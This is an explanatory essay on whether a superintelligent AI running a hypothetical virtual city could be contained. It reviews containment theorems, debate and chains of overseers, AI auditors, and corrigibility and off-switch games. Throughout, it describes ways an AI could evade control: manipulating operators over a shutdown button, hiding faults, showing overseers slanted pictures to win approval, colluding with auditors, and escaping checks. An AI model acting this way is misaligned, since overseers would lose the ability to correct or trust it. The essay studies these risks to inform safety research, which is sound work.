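The Max Planck Society announced the result under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is much stronger than the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if people can stop it whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. A barrier that blocks everything fails that test, because it blocks harmless actions too. But if a feeding pump takes no instructions from the city, nobody has to work out which instructions are harmful. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the operators' seals, which limit what the AI can reach without anyone having to predict what it will do.

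*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes a different objection: the operators don't need to check every possible program, because they only want to run one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Even Yampolskiy notes that the impossibility proof works only for arbitrary programs.

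The assumption that a superintelligence could run any program is meant to close this gap, but CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER also points out that a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program by hand. People rarely do, because they act for reasons. Alfonseca drew a gloomier lesson from the same comparison. Yuan (2021), reporting on the proof for an AI news site, quotes him asking whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but a safeguard such as a bank vault can work without predicting what every burglar will do.

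CSER is right about the logic, but it is much less clear that anyone could prove something useful about a particular superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues say that existing proof methods work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that an AI meant to deal with epidemics and poverty couldn't be so restricted. CSER agrees that a program can be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that designers should build the guarantee into the AI's structure, along with a limit that always makes it stop, instead of trying to check a finished model.

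If the AI can rewrite itself, its operators would also have to check each new version or forbid such changes. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a safety certificate does not automatically carry over to the next version while the AI is still developing in the way that makes it general.

Humans could also refuse to run anything they can't verify. Pérez-Acle describes Linux's eBPF checker, which admits small extension programs to the operating system only if it can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that the computer checks before running the program. These checkers reject some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules must leave out infinitely many safe ones, including one about as long as the rules themselves. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness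 of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar result for systems above a certain complexity, and likewise favours a separate proof for each case.

This would suit the city quite well. To change the tides, the AI would have to supply a proof that the new tides could never rise above the quay. If the proof failed, the tides would stay as they were. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the AI could use its superior ability to find the proof, and the operators could check it with a simple program they understood. Refusing a harmless change would rarely hurt anyone, unless the change was meant to fix something urgent.

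Finally, Turing's proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, a checker could therefore run the program for 2^m steps and determine whether it ever does harm. But with only 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, that is about 2 × 10^90 steps, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves, under standard assumptions, that any checker that is always right needs a number of steps on that scale for some programs.

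Programs that difficult seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and left out those he couldn't classify. Among the longest programs, a checker that watched only the first eight steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones, but watching 128 steps caught every unsafe program of any length. The program that defeats his checkers looks up a checker's verdict on it and does the opposite. These results are reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a superintelligence with a reason to get past the checker.

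Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checking might make errors arbitrarily rare, but never impossible. They note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and that no smartphone app has yet started a nuclear war. They don't think it is obvious that a superintelligence would be safe in the same way. Their theorem matters most to someone who demands complete certainty, as Yampolskiy does, because it rules out one way of getting it.

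Even a perfect checker would need someone to define harm. In the proof, harming humans is a single operation that the program either performs or doesn't, and Pérez-Acle says his own forbidden operation is not a model of harm. Flooding the harbour could be such an operation. But an AI that made the meeting hall draughty to discourage debate might never perform a forbidden operation, so the checker would approve every change.

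## Oversight with the help of other machines

Even if the AI had performed no forbidden operation, a person who compared temperature records might notice that the meeting hall was getting colder while the gardens were not, and ask why. But the AI changes thousands of things a day, for reasons people may not be able to follow, so nobody would know which records to compare.

Scalable oversight refers to methods in which weaker judges, helped by machines, supervise a stronger AI. The hope is that people can check an expert's work without being as skilled as the expert. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can check 89 and 97 in a minute. When even checking is too hard, another machine could show people where the work goes wrong. This is a reply to premise 3 of the argument from superior capability, that a vast gap lets the AI defeat whatever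 people do. People would still be far less able than the AI, but they would have other machines to help them.

### Two AIs argue and a person decides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed setting two equally capable AIs against each other. Both answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one AI, Alice, suggests Alaska while the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle a small dispute about passports instead of comparing every holiday destination.

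The AIs learn from the verdicts during training. If honest arguments win, both AIs should learn to be honest, and developers can then use their answers without holding a debate each time. The method depends on the claim that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think only experiments can show whether that is true in a particular setting.

They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems take. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q.

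| Help the judge gets | When the answer to q is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One adviser, who offers a proof x | There is some x for which H accepts q and x | NP |
| Two debaters who play perfectly | Alice has a statement for which, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on, until H accepts | PSPACE |

For NP questions it doesn't matter whether the adviser is honest, because a false proof fails the check. If someone asks whether a boat can visit all forty islands in a day, the adviser can show a route and the judge can add up the times. But if no such route exists, there may be no short proof of that. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved that it is larger.

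Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to explain how a short debate can settle such a large question, and the same method would work in the harbour city. Suppose the operators ask how many of its million inhabitants saw a false picture of the harbour at noon. Alice says twelve, but the true number is forty. She has to give a separate count for each half of the inhabitants, and the two counts have to add up to twelve. At least one count must be wrong, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one inhabitant is left, and the judge compares that inhabitant's picture with the record.

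The method works only if Bob knows which half contains the error and wants to expose it, the judge gets the last small comparison right, and the record is true. The general theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only".

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw each whole image and chose which six pixels to show an AI judge. One debater argued for the wrong digit, and it could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. The judge was right 88.9 percent of the time with the debaters' pixels, compared with 59.4 percent with six random pixels.

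### When nobody can find the mistake

A dishonest debater can exploit the fact that real AIs have limited computing power. In the 2018 scheme, the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which a polynomial number is enough. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge, instead of narrowing it to one small dispute.

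Even when a debate narrows the dispute, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into very hard pieces. Both sides may know that one of the pieces is false without being able to find it. Suppose the AI that runs the city defends a new feeding schedule for the residents with an argument of 100,000 steps. An opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong and still lose because he can't name the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments.

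*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the prover gains nothing by hiding an error where neither debater can find it. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she can't find a mistake in Bob's estimates, he wins.

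They prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using a comparable amount of computing. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. An argument with 100 steps that all have to hold is not stable. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99 percent and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion's probability is only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The new rules reject such arguments even when they are correct. That is probably the right way to err for a feeding schedule, since the residents can stay on the old one while the AI looks for a more stable argument.

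The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the six authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with a stronger guarantee. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question, not only on average. Any protocol that uses people's judgments without knowing anything about how they reach them needs a minimum number of judgments to find a flawed claim, and this protocol needs roughly that many. To do better, researchers would have to learn something about how people judge.

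### Debates with human judges

The theorems can't show how well people judge debates, and experiments have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The city's operators would be like the judges who couldn't see the text, because only the machines could read all the records.

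Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of the same AI model, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one of the answers, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

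These gains are real, but random guessing would have been right half the time, and 57.6 percent accuracy is too low for people guarding a city. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. This is a problem for the city, which would produce far more disputes than people could judge, so its operators would be tempted to let AI judges settle most of them.

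*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style could sway human judges. Its 369 participants read debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a slanted early framing. On average, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

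The researchers kept only the slanted debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Only one side used the tricks, and their effects might cancel out if both sides did. But style would then decide some cases that evidence should have decided, and a superintelligence could presumably find better tricks than jargon.

### Chains of overseers

Overseeing a much stronger AI might be easier in stages. People could check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would work. They scored AI models with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each model had a rating for general ability, taken from a public leaderboard, and in each of four games it had one rating as overseer and another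 as the player trying to defeat oversight. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how well oversight would work against an AI 400 points ahead in general ability, with the best number of stages for each game.

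| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group find the secret enemy among its members | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third AI | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who guesses would already score 50 percent, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. As the supervised AI gets stronger, the estimates for the other games fall, and Debate's levels off at about 50 percent.

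More encouragingly, in every game except Backdoor Code, extra general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent. But the games were simple, and the models tried to deceive only because they were instructed to. A model may be much better or worse at really escaping than at acting out an escape in a story.

Whether a chain helps depends on how much the task favours the overseer. The formulas that Engels and colleagues use give the following chances when the last AI is 400 points ahead of the first overseer and general ability helps both sides equally.

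| Overseer's advantage when both are equally able | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Every stage has to succeed, so if checking is only as easy as deceiving, adding stages only adds chances to fail. If checking is easier, a chain of stages helps a little. It can help much more across a wider gap, but only if each stage gives people an AI they can trust at the next. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but a mistake at the second could easily make the third and fourth fail.

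In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, AI developers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They supported further work on debate and on chains of overseers, but warned that methods such as debate might not scale to superhuman systems. They also pointed out that developers are handing more oversight to AIs whose alignment nobody has verified. They cautioned that better oversight could encourage developers to build AIs that people can't reliably monitor.

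### A second AI reads the city's records

In a city of a million people, 1,000 human auditors can watch very little, but a second AI could read everything and report to the operators through an independent channel. Suppose the AI running the city deceives ten people for an hour, and the auditing AI detects nine of these deceptions but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other inhabitants. The operators would receive about 109 cases, few enough for the human auditors to review them all. If the auditors had instead watched inhabitants at random, they would have had about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one of the deceptions.

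The auditing AI could also give the exact minute and picture it objects to. The first AI could answer, the auditing AI could reply, and a person would decide. Debate is meant to produce small disputes like this one.

Oversight by other machines fails if the first AI writes the records they rely on. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if no one ever reveals the coin. Everything that visitors and residents perceive in the virtual city travels down a cable, so its builders could have a simple recorder with a fixed program copy it on the way, which isn't possible in a physical town. The AI could still send a woman a picture of empty water, but it couldn't then add a boat to the record of what she saw. The recorder wouldn't show whether a resident's feeding tube was clean, so the nurse would still have to look. It also wouldn't help uploaded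 people whose minds run on the AI's own computers, because no cable separates them from the AI.

A harder problem is that the operators may have no better reason to trust the auditing AI than the one it audits. If the auditor is equally capable, they have two superintelligences to control, and the first AI may fool a much weaker auditor. Debate requires equally capable AIs that compete, while a chain of oversight starts from a weaker AI that people already trust.

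An AI auditor may be unreliable even if it has no bad intentions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. Months later the company tried again with better models and tools, including a second AI as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same setup gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000.

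The operators can test their auditor without understanding how it works. With the consent of volunteers, they could show 100 people a false harbour and see whether the auditor reports every case. If it concealed 5 percent of the deceptions it found, its chance of passing would be 0.95^100, about 0.6 percent. But this works only if the auditor can't tell the tests from real deceptions. People can catch false accusations by checking them, but they need tests like these to find out whether the auditor is leaving deceptions unreported.

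Correct reports can also do harm. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an AI can win a debate with a correct answer and still choose its arguments to serve a second, hidden aim. An auditing AI might report only real faults but select and present them so that the operators gradually give it more power. The operators could limit this risk by keeping the auditor's job narrow and having someone else decide how to respond to its reports.

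The two AIs might also collude. Both could prefer a city with less human interference. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents worked together without permission. Engels and colleagues accept that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, but they leave the problem aside. The usual answer is to reward each AI for exposing the other and to keep them from communicating. Preventing communication is difficult here because the auditing AI must read what the first AI produces. Rewards would also do little to influence an AI that expects to gain more by escaping human control.

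Using several auditing AIs would help, because one honest report is enough if people can check it. If three auditors each had an independent 20 percent chance of colluding, the chance that all three did so would be 0.8 percent. If they were copies of one model, that chance could be close to 20 percent. The operators should therefore use auditors from different developers, although AIs trained on similar data may still share weaknesses.

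Some questions can't be settled with evidence that anyone can check. Records might show that a meeting hall in the virtual world got colder each year and that fewer people went to it, but not why the AI let this happen. An AI that reliably reported what it knew would solve this, but getting an AI to do so is still an open problem. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can show that nobody could settle the question in the time available. Under that rule, an honest AI auditor could say that it can't establish the motive.

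The operators don't always need to know the AI's motive, though. They could require the AI to keep the hall as warm as the gardens, and the auditing AI could check that every day. Or they could put the burden of proof on the AI, as in the debate between prover and estimator, and reject any change to public meeting places that the AI can't justify with a stable argument. This would protect the hall but also block some harmless improvements.

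Other questions are about what the inhabitants ought to want, such as whether fewer quarrels in a city are worth having fewer public meetings. Two AIs debating such a question could raise considerations people had missed, but people couldn't check a record to see which AI was right. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. The inhabitants would have to decide for themselves, though the auditing AI could at least check that their votes weren't altered before being counted.

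## An AI that accepts correction, and rules fixed in advance

The operators would need fewer auditors if the AI accepted correction willingly, or if people decided what it may do before switching it on. Both approaches address premise 2 of the argument from superior capability, that the AI would have goals that human control obstructs.

A corrigible AI, as described in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure breaks, it repairs the fault or at least reports it. It also makes sure that any new AI it builds is corrigible. In the harbour city, such an AI would tell the operators about a loose wire behind the stop button, even if nobody else was likely to notice.

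### Why a stop button is hard to design for

Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, in which programmers can press a button to shut an AI down. The AI should do its work until they press the button, then shut down. It should neither prevent them from pressing it nor cause them to, and any AI it builds should obey the button as well.

Rewarding an AI for shutting down can give it a reason to manipulate its operators. Suppose the AI expects 100 points for running the city and gets 50 for shutting down after somebody presses the button. It then gains by hiding its faults so that nobody wants to press. If shutting down earns 150 points, it gains by frightening the operators into pressing. Penalties for deception don't remove the incentive, because the AI still gains by misleading people in ways the programmers' definition of deception missed. Soares and colleagues compare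 adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Soares and colleagues also tried adjusting the reward so that the AI always expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, a variation on a technique devised by their co-author Stuart Armstrong. The AI then has no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, but it also has no incentive to keep the button useful. If it builds a second AI to manage the tides, it has no reason to spend even an extra minute making that AI obey the button. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but it makes an AI act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

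The variation that Soares and colleagues tried also rewards an AI for causing its own shutdown. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10 points, and the adjustment makes a press worth the same amount. The AI therefore expects 10 points however the coin lands. An AI like this would arrange its own shutdown whenever things went badly, and if it couldn't reach the button, it might do something destructive so that people would press it.

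Soares and colleagues left the problem open. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents simple agents that meet all five of their requirements, along with a case in which an agent meets them and is still less corrigible than people would like. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the AI's single goal with five ranked ones: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do the assigned task. The AI maximises

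U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

U₁ to U₅ measure how well the AI meets each goal, and the weights α₁ to α₅ shrink so steeply that success at the task can't make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that in a single decision, the AI's best policy is always to wait for a person's answer. He extends the result to long series of decisions and to AIs that build other AIs. If developers can teach the AI the five goals only approximately, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on the errors in what it learns.

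This is progress on the button problem, but Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An AI can obey perfectly and leave people worse off, or help them and refuse to stop. To get both, he assumes that switching the AI off does no harm on average, and that a vigilant person will switch it off whenever the evidence she has favours doing so. The first assumption fails for uploaded people who have no backup copy. The second is hard to meet when the person sees only what the AI draws. His truthfulness goal doesn't fully solve this, because the AI could make only true statements and still not mention the residents' neglected bodies.

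Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her. That condition is sensible in most settings, but in the city the AI influences everyone all day through the weather, the light and the people they happen to meet, so its builders would have to decide which of these influences are inappropriate.

### An AI that asks because it is unsure

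*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the AI its own reason to keep an off switch. The AI's goal is whatever is best for one person, but it has only partial information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the AI is considering moving the city's fish market. The move is worth +10 to its human overseer with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and she knows which value is correct. Moving the market without asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI asks, she allows the good move and stops the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

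Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always chooses what is better for her, an AI never does worse by asking her before it acts, and does strictly better when it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. An AI has no similar reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the AI's plan is bad.

People make mistakes, though, and a confident AI has less to learn from asking them. Suppose the AI is 90 percent sure that the move is good, and the person it asks gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Acting is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Asking is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 6.25, so the AI moves the market without asking.

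| How sure the AI is that the move is good | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which it still asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Sometimes the AI would be right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence may see most adults much as we see the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to every pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

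Designers could keep the AI unsure on purpose, but it would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from, and an AI that runs a city has an enormous number. The AI also has to be unsure about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that must maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would try to find out, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

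Another weakness, which matters especially in a virtual world, is that the game assumes the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The AI that runs the city has other sources, because it watches everyone all the time. It could even run a copy of an uploaded person, ask the copy about the fish market, and then delete it, without the original ever finding out.

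### When the AI chooses what people see

In practice, the person and the AI each know things that the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can lead an AI to act without giving the person a chance to switch it off, even when the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares their goals.

In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the AI knows whether the deletion program is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. The old program gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. The new program gains 5 on the new system but crashes the old one, losing 5. If the AI always asks, her best policy is to allow the program only on the new system, which earns 1 point on average. If the AI instead runs the old program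 without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, there is a best policy under which it never asks. In the city, the AI already knows what the inhabitants see, hear and say to one another. It may take longer to learn their wishes, but the inhabitants reveal a little more of them every day. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which a simple remedy, either giving the person more information or giving the AI less, made the AI defer less often.

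Even an AI that shares a person's goals can have a reason to hide information from her, according to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024). If she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, the AI may withhold some to make the decision easier. It may also restrict what she sees to learn her preferences from her choices, though this reason disappears if she can tell it what she wants. Emmons and colleagues show that she can still form accurate probabilities if she knows the AI's policy for hiding information. But the inhabitants of the city would have great trouble discovering that policy.

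Suppose the AI in the fish market example doesn't share her goals and wants to move the market for its own reasons. It asks her every time, and always shows her a picture that makes the move look good, so she always approves. The average result is −2, the same as if the AI had never asked, even though the records show that it always had permission.

Now suppose she has an independent channel about as good as the nurse who checked the residents' bodies, and it lets her approve 95 percent of good moves and stop half of the bad ones. The average becomes 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.7. This is better than refusing every move, so the AI's questions are worth answering even if the independent channel is mediocre.

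An aligned AI that is unsure what is good for the human usually has a good reason not to deceive her, because it learns nothing from an answer it has manipulated. The off-switch game therefore gives some support to honesty as well as deference, but only in an AI that already wants what is good for her.

### When acting alone is safe

An AI that asked about every change to the city would swamp the operators, who would soon approve its requests in bulk. Overman and Bayati therefore study a long series of decisions in which asking and overseeing both carry penalties. Their main theorem is that, under certain conditions, if an AI stops asking in one kind of situation, changes nothing else, and is no worse off as a result, then the person is no worse off either.

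The theorem requires the game to be a Markov potential game. This means that the long-run values for the AI and the person contain a common part, Φ:

V(AI) = Φ + a part that the AI's own policy can't change

V(person) = Φ + a part that her own policy can't change

The other condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that the separate part of the person's value doesn't fall when the AI stops asking. The proof is that when the AI stops asking, its own separate part stays the same, so if it is no worse off, Φ hasn't fallen. The person's separate part hasn't fallen either, so she is no worse off.

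The result follows largely from the conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give the AI and the person identical rewards, which makes it unsurprising that what helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as a specification for designers and also prove a weaker version of the theorem. If the two values never differ by more than δ, the person is sure to gain whenever the AI gains more than 2δ. If the values could differ by 50 points, a change that earned the AI 80 would not be guaranteed to help the person.

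The ask-burden assumption also excludes people who value being asked for its own sake, including anyone who wants both good decisions and a say in how the city works. The theorem can show that such a person loses nothing except her say when the AI stops consulting her, but that loss is what a defender of human control would worry about.

Overman and Bayati tested the game on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They trained two language models to play the AI and the person. The AI learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and only 3.9 percent of safe ones. This is encouraging evidence that two models can learn when to ask, but the game still needs to be tested with real people as overseers. The designers also marked the risky steps and set the penalties in advance, which would be much harder to do for a whole city.

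### A world whose rules people write first

Perhaps people could answer the important questions once, before the AI starts. Vladimir Slepnev, writing online as cousin_it, proposed a thought experiment in which people design a simple virtual world, made of polygons and textures instead of atoms, and write explicit rules for everything that can happen in it. The inhabitants' brains stay outside the world and control characters inside it. The builders then start a powerful AI whose goal is to make the universe's conscious experiences match those these people would have living in this world.

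Human wishes are about things like houses and friends, which an AI acting in the physical world has to translate into physics. A designed world is appealing because it can match human ideas exactly. For example, people disagree about when a developing embryo becomes a person, but a reader of the proposal suggested that the virtual world could settle this by rule, with the AI creating a child's mind at the moment of birth.

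Slepnev compared the task to writing a video game. People can write a game that most players would enjoy, even though nobody can write the best possible one. He accepted that his world would waste a lot of potential and leave little room for science. He offered it as a lower bound, something clearly better than extinction, and hoped people would find a better plan.

The AI's goal has to cover conscious experience everywhere because an AI that cared only about the city might create suffering minds elsewhere, perhaps while simulating possible futures. The builders would therefore need to solve the problem of consciousness, which nobody has done. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely about such proposals, pointed out that the solution would have to keep working even if the AI discovered that the laws of physics were not what people thought.

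He also asked whether the inhabitants could change the AI's values later. Slepnev said they couldn't. Wei Dai said a utopia would have to let him become smarter and work out, for instance, whether larger minds have more valuable experiences and how many new people there should be. The answers would have to make a real difference to the world. Slepnev didn't trust philosophy that far from ordinary life. If an enhanced version of himself reported finding a strange, hugely valuable situation, he would suspect the conclusion depended on arbitrary choices somebody had made while enhancing him.

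Wei Dai observed that if the inhabitants can change the AI's values, the designers have to stop the AI from manipulating the inhabitants' reasoning and keep the inhabitants' values from drifting. He thought this was the main difficulty in more ambitious proposals too. If the rules are fixed, the people who wrote them control the AI until they start it, and nobody controls it afterwards. A child born in the city after those people had died could never change the rules she lived under.

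A constitution that people can amend only slowly might be a reasonable compromise. For example, the inhabitants might need two large majorities ten years apart to change a rule, which would give them time to notice if somebody had misled them. But ten years is also plenty of time for the AI to persuade people, and all their conversations would still pass through it.

### Controls that nobody can take away

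Slepnev suggested dealing with pain and abuse inside the world by giving people control buttons that others can't take away. One might stop pain, another might block a stalker, and a third might let the person leave.

A critic replied that internet users already have such a button, because they can switch off the computer, yet online harassment is still a problem. A victim who leaves loses her friends and perhaps her job, while the harasser stays.

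A right to leave is therefore only as valuable as the life a person could have outside. After twenty years in the city, a resident would need a body that still worked and somewhere to live. An uploaded person would need someone to pay for her new computers indefinitely. The builders could set aside money and equipment for this on the first day. Otherwise, the button might be useless to most people even if it worked perfectly.

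The AI could also leave the button alone and persuade people not to press it. One safeguard would be a fixed program, outside the AI's reach, that disconnected all residents for a week each year and let them return only if they asked to. They could spend the week talking to people in the physical world and checking what they had been told. Many residents would resent this, and some might be too frail for it, but it would protect them much better than a button that nobody had pressed for decades.

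In Slepnev's world, the AI would enforce the rules because its goal would require it to. The outcome would depend on stating that goal correctly. A critic of a similar proposal objected that "humans in control of their own worlds" is very hard to describe in terms of quarks or pixels. An AI might kill everyone and grow new "humans" who met the definition and did whatever suited the AI, or it might give the controls to the people who were easiest to manipulate. The critic thought that anyone who could rule out such tricks might as well build an AI they could safely tell to do the right thing.

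Slepnev's version prevents the crudest trick by specifying particular existing brains. But it also needs rules for creating new brains, and after a few generations everyone in the city would have been created under those rules.

### One universe each

Slepnev's proposal needs a single set of rules that everyone can live with. Yampolskiy thinks it is probably impossible to merge everybody's values without sacrificing some people's interests. In *Personal Universes* (2019), he instead proposes giving each person a simulated universe, run by a superintelligent AI that adjusts it to that person's values. One neighbour could then have a harbour wall and the other an open view of the sea.

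People who accepted a common set of values could share a universe, but each would get less of what they wanted, so Yampolskiy would give them a "divorce" option. This would settle the argument about the wall, but it would work less well for a daughter who wanted to live with both parents. She could divide her time between them, or the AI could imitate whichever parent was missing.

The divorce also separates people only from one another, because someone who leaves a shared universe moves to another one that a superintelligence runs. Yampolskiy adds that users should probably forget they are in a simulation, so they don't come to feel that nothing around them is real. But a person who has forgotten this can't ask to leave and has no reason to wonder who runs her world.

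Yampolskiy's proposal doesn't support his claim that if one of these AIs fails, the existential risk stays inside its simulated universe and doesn't reach humanity as a whole. He assumes that the AI is well aligned, in which case there should be little risk to contain. If it isn't aligned, containment depends on the security of the computers, which he leaves to future work. He acknowledges that some users might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world, and that another superintelligence might have to divide resources between the universes. If that superintelligence failed, it could affect all of them.

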